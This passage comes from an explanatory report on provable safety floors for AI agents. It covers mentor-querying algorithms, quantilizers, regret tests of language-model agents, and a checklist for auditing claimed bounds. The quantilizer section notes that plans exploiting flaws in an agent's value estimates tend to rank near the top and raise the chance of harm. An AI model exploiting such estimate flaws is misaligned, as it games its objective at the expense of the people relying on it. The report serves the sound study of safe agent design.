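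4. Otherwise, take the proposed action.
5. On a small random share of steps, ask the mentor in any case, and divide the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer by e.

The third step provides safety because the agent never takes an action on its own unless it has seen the mentor take it in a similar state. This helps only if similar states call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that if the agent uses an action the mentor chose in another state, the probabilities of what happens next change by at most L times the distance between the two states.

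Suppose a run lasts a million steps and each state is described by a single number. The figures here leave out a logarithm, L and the complexity of the list of policies. The set distance is 0.001, and the agent makes about 32,000 random queries. It learns enough from these to take a wrong action in a familiar state only about 32 times. Each such error adds at most 0.001 to the chance of leaving the mentor's course, so the total chance is about 3%. Leaving that course could forfeit the reward of every remaining step, so the regret is about 32,000 units, or 3% of the maximum.

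If each state is described by n numbers and the agent runs for T steps, both the regret and the number of queries are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Divided by T, both approach zero as T grows, so the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient. But this happens much more slowly when n is large.

| Numbers describing a state | Share of steps with a query, in a million steps | Steps needed to bring that share down to 1% |
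|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a reliable measure of how unfamiliar a state is, which remains an open problem, and producing the list of candidate policies takes a lot of computation. The agent also learns only from the mentor, not from rewards, so the theorem guarantees only performance close to the mentor's. According to their survey of earlier work, Vanessa Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent can surpass its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. Kosoy's result requires finitely many states and possible environments.

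The list of policies has to be reasonably simple. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complex, an agent that asks for help on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when a perfectly safe policy exists. In their construction, the state is a random number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into many small sections, each with its own safe action. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and two actions, and the wrong action causes a catastrophe with probability 1 in 20,000 at the middle of a section and less towards its edges. An agent that can ask 1,000 times in a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. Its chance of surviving the run is about 0.001%, while the mentor is certain to survive.

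### Limiting how far the agent departs from a trusted policy

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016 as a safer alternative to an agent that always picks the action with the highest estimated value. It needs no mentor or measure of harm, but it requires a trusted policy that chooses at random among many possible actions or plans. The agent ranks these by estimated value, keeps the top-ranked ones that make up a fraction q of the trusted policy's probability, and draws from that fraction at random. For example, with q = 0.01, the company could have the trusted policy propose 1,000 plans and then pick one of the ten best at random.

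Keeping a share q and scaling it up to 1 multiplies probabilities by 1/q. An action that the trusted policy takes with probability p therefore has a probability of at most p/q under the quantilizer. Multiplying by the harm of each action and adding up gives

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted policy.

If the trusted policy's expected harm is 10⁻⁶ per decision and q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10⁻⁴. An error bound of 2.7% would allow expected harm of up to 0.027, 270 times as much. The quantilizer's limit also covers kinds of harm that nobody thought to measure, because the proof doesn't depend on the ranking.

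Taylor proved that, by the agent's own estimates, the quantilizer has the highest expected value of any rule that keeps to the same limit for every possible kind of harm. Because any action could turn out to be harmful, such a rule can't raise the probability of any action by more than a factor of 1/q. Expected value is highest when the rule raises the probability of the highest-ranked actions by exactly that factor, as the quantilizer does.

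The company would need about three million trials with no harmful result to establish the figure of 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence by testing alone. If the true figure is 10⁻⁴, the limit rises to 1% per decision. The full factor of 100 could plausibly occur, because plans that exploit a flaw in the estimates tend to rank near the top. If the harmful plans are all in the top 1%, the quantilizer chooses them exactly 100 times as often as the trusted policy does.

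The limit also applies to one decision at a time. Over 7,300 daily decisions, a harm of 10⁻⁴ per decision adds up to 0.73, compared with 0.0073 for the trusted policy. The risk can grow by more than a factor of 100 when a disaster takes several steps. Suppose it needs three actions in a row, and the trusted policy takes each with probability 1 in 100, so it takes all three once in a million attempts. If each action ranks in the top 1%, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes all three with certainty. The company can avoid this by drawing complete plans instead of single actions, so that the factor of 100 applies only once per plan.

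The limit that makes a quantilizer safe also keeps it from being inventive. If the trusted policy would propose a brilliant plan once in a billion attempts, the quantilizer chooses it at most once in ten million. A smaller q would make both brilliant and disastrous plans more likely.

### Regret of language-model agents

A capable language model may not need an algorithm around it if it already learns well enough from its results. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving models repeated decisions and measuring their regret. Under full feedback, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds for a large portion of the reward sequences they tried, including some that changed arbitrarily. But GPT-4 failed on some simple sequences, and the researchers avoided calling any model a no-regret learner.

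Park, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, trained models to achieve lower regret. They let a model play a repeated decision problem many times, trained it on the runs with the lowest regret, including its written reasoning, and repeated the process. The training problems had 25 rounds and three actions. The table shows results for Gemma-2-9b-it under full feedback, over 50 runs of 50 rounds each. The standard algorithm is follow-the-regularised-leader, a family that includes exponential weights.

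| Rewards | Standard algorithm, average and worst regret | Model before training | Model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from a normal distribution | 28 and 50 | 21 and 137 | 20 and 93 |
| Drawn from a uniform distribution | 39 and 55 | 28 and 227 | 12 and 122 |
| Following a sine wave | 12 and 54 | 18 and 187 | 13 and 140 |

The trained model has lower average regret than the algorithm in two of the three tests, but its worst run is about two to three times as bad in all of them. A safety floor depends on the worst run. Under bandit feedback, the trained model's worst regret was 172, compared with 195 before training and 41 for UCB, a standard algorithm that picks the option with the highest plausible reward. Training made no statistically significant difference to the distribution of final regret there.

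Park, Chen and colleagues also fitted curves to see whether regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. It did in all three full-feedback tests, even before training. These curves describe only the rounds that took place, so they set no limit on regret in round 51. Regret counted from the first round would also not reveal an agent that adapts too slowly after a long stable period. Their proof covers a much simpler system, a single layer of the kind that language models stack by the dozen. With normally distributed rewards and an idealised form of the training, this layer becomes follow-the-regularised-leader. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) also deals with a single layer.

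Other tests show how these failures happen. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Gemma2 27B's reasoning about which option to take was correct 87% of the time, but in 58% of those cases it then took the best option it had already tried. Training two smaller models on their own reasoning and rewards lowered their regret. The agents in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) had to learn which of their peers to rely on. They often settled on one after a few noisy results and did not recover from a bad choice, while UCB kept adjusting.

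Models also have a prior from the associations that words carry. *Semantic Bandits* compared options whose names hinted at the right choice with options whose names hinted at a wrong one. The table gives the range of normalised regret after nine turns with three options, across three settings (an abstract problem, a farm and a clothing shop).

| Model | Helpful names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|
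| Qwen3-32B | 0.00–0.03 | 0.71–0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.00–0.04 | 0.79–1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.13–0.15 | 0.17–0.27 |

*Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that OLMo tried only one of the three options in the clothing shop when the names were misleading. Exponential weights can't fail this way because it doesn't use the names.

Most of the models named here are small or old, and stronger ones may explore much better, but better results would still be observations rather than proven bounds. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) found that only a few papers combining language models with bandits offer strong guarantees, particularly for changing or hostile environments, and that the proofs often simplify how the language model behaves.

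The company can get a proved bound without proving anything about the model. If it treats the model and the script as two baselines and uses fixed share to choose between them, the 2.7% bound holds however badly the model explores. The proof uses only the two policies' rewards, but it still requires full feedback and an environment that doesn't react, so the bound doesn't cover the missing backups.

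### Checking a claimed floor

Experience alone takes a long time to refute an error bound. Suppose the agent suffers a total loss every day while the script would do no harm. The agent could still recover if the script later began losing everything and the agent stopped losing anything. With an error bound of 2.7%, it would take more than fourteen years of such losses before the agent could no longer get back within the bound. The interval limit gives a much earlier warning. Fixed share is guaranteed not to fall more than 92 units behind either baseline in any 180 days, so a larger gap means that the software has a fault or that one of the guarantee's conditions does not hold.

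Most other failures have signs that the company can look for before it relies on the floor.

| Item | What the claim should specify | What would reveal a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The trusted policy, how much harm it does, and the states from which it is safe | In a simulator, the policy does harm when it starts from states the agent has reached |
| Reward range | The least and greatest harm possible in one period, and the kinds of harm left out | A loss beyond the stated range, or an audit that finds harm on days with good scores |
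| Start point | Whether the bound counts from the first period or from every period | In a test, the best baseline changes after a long stable period and the agent stays with the old one |
| Feedback | Whether the agent sees what every baseline would have earned, and how soon | A baseline's logged rewards differ from what it earns when someone runs it |
| Reactions | How long an action can affect later harm, and which actions are irreversible | In a randomised trial, a baseline's logged reward depends on the agent's earlier actions; for irreversible actions, only a warning from someone who knows them comes in time |
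| Size of ε | The error bound and the tolerable harm, in the same units and over the same period | The baseline's harm plus ε exceeds the tolerable harm, or the longest run of losses that ε permits does |
| Evidence | Whether someone proved the bound for the software in use or only observed low regret in tests | Changing the names or order of the options changes the agent's choices, or one run does far worse than the average |
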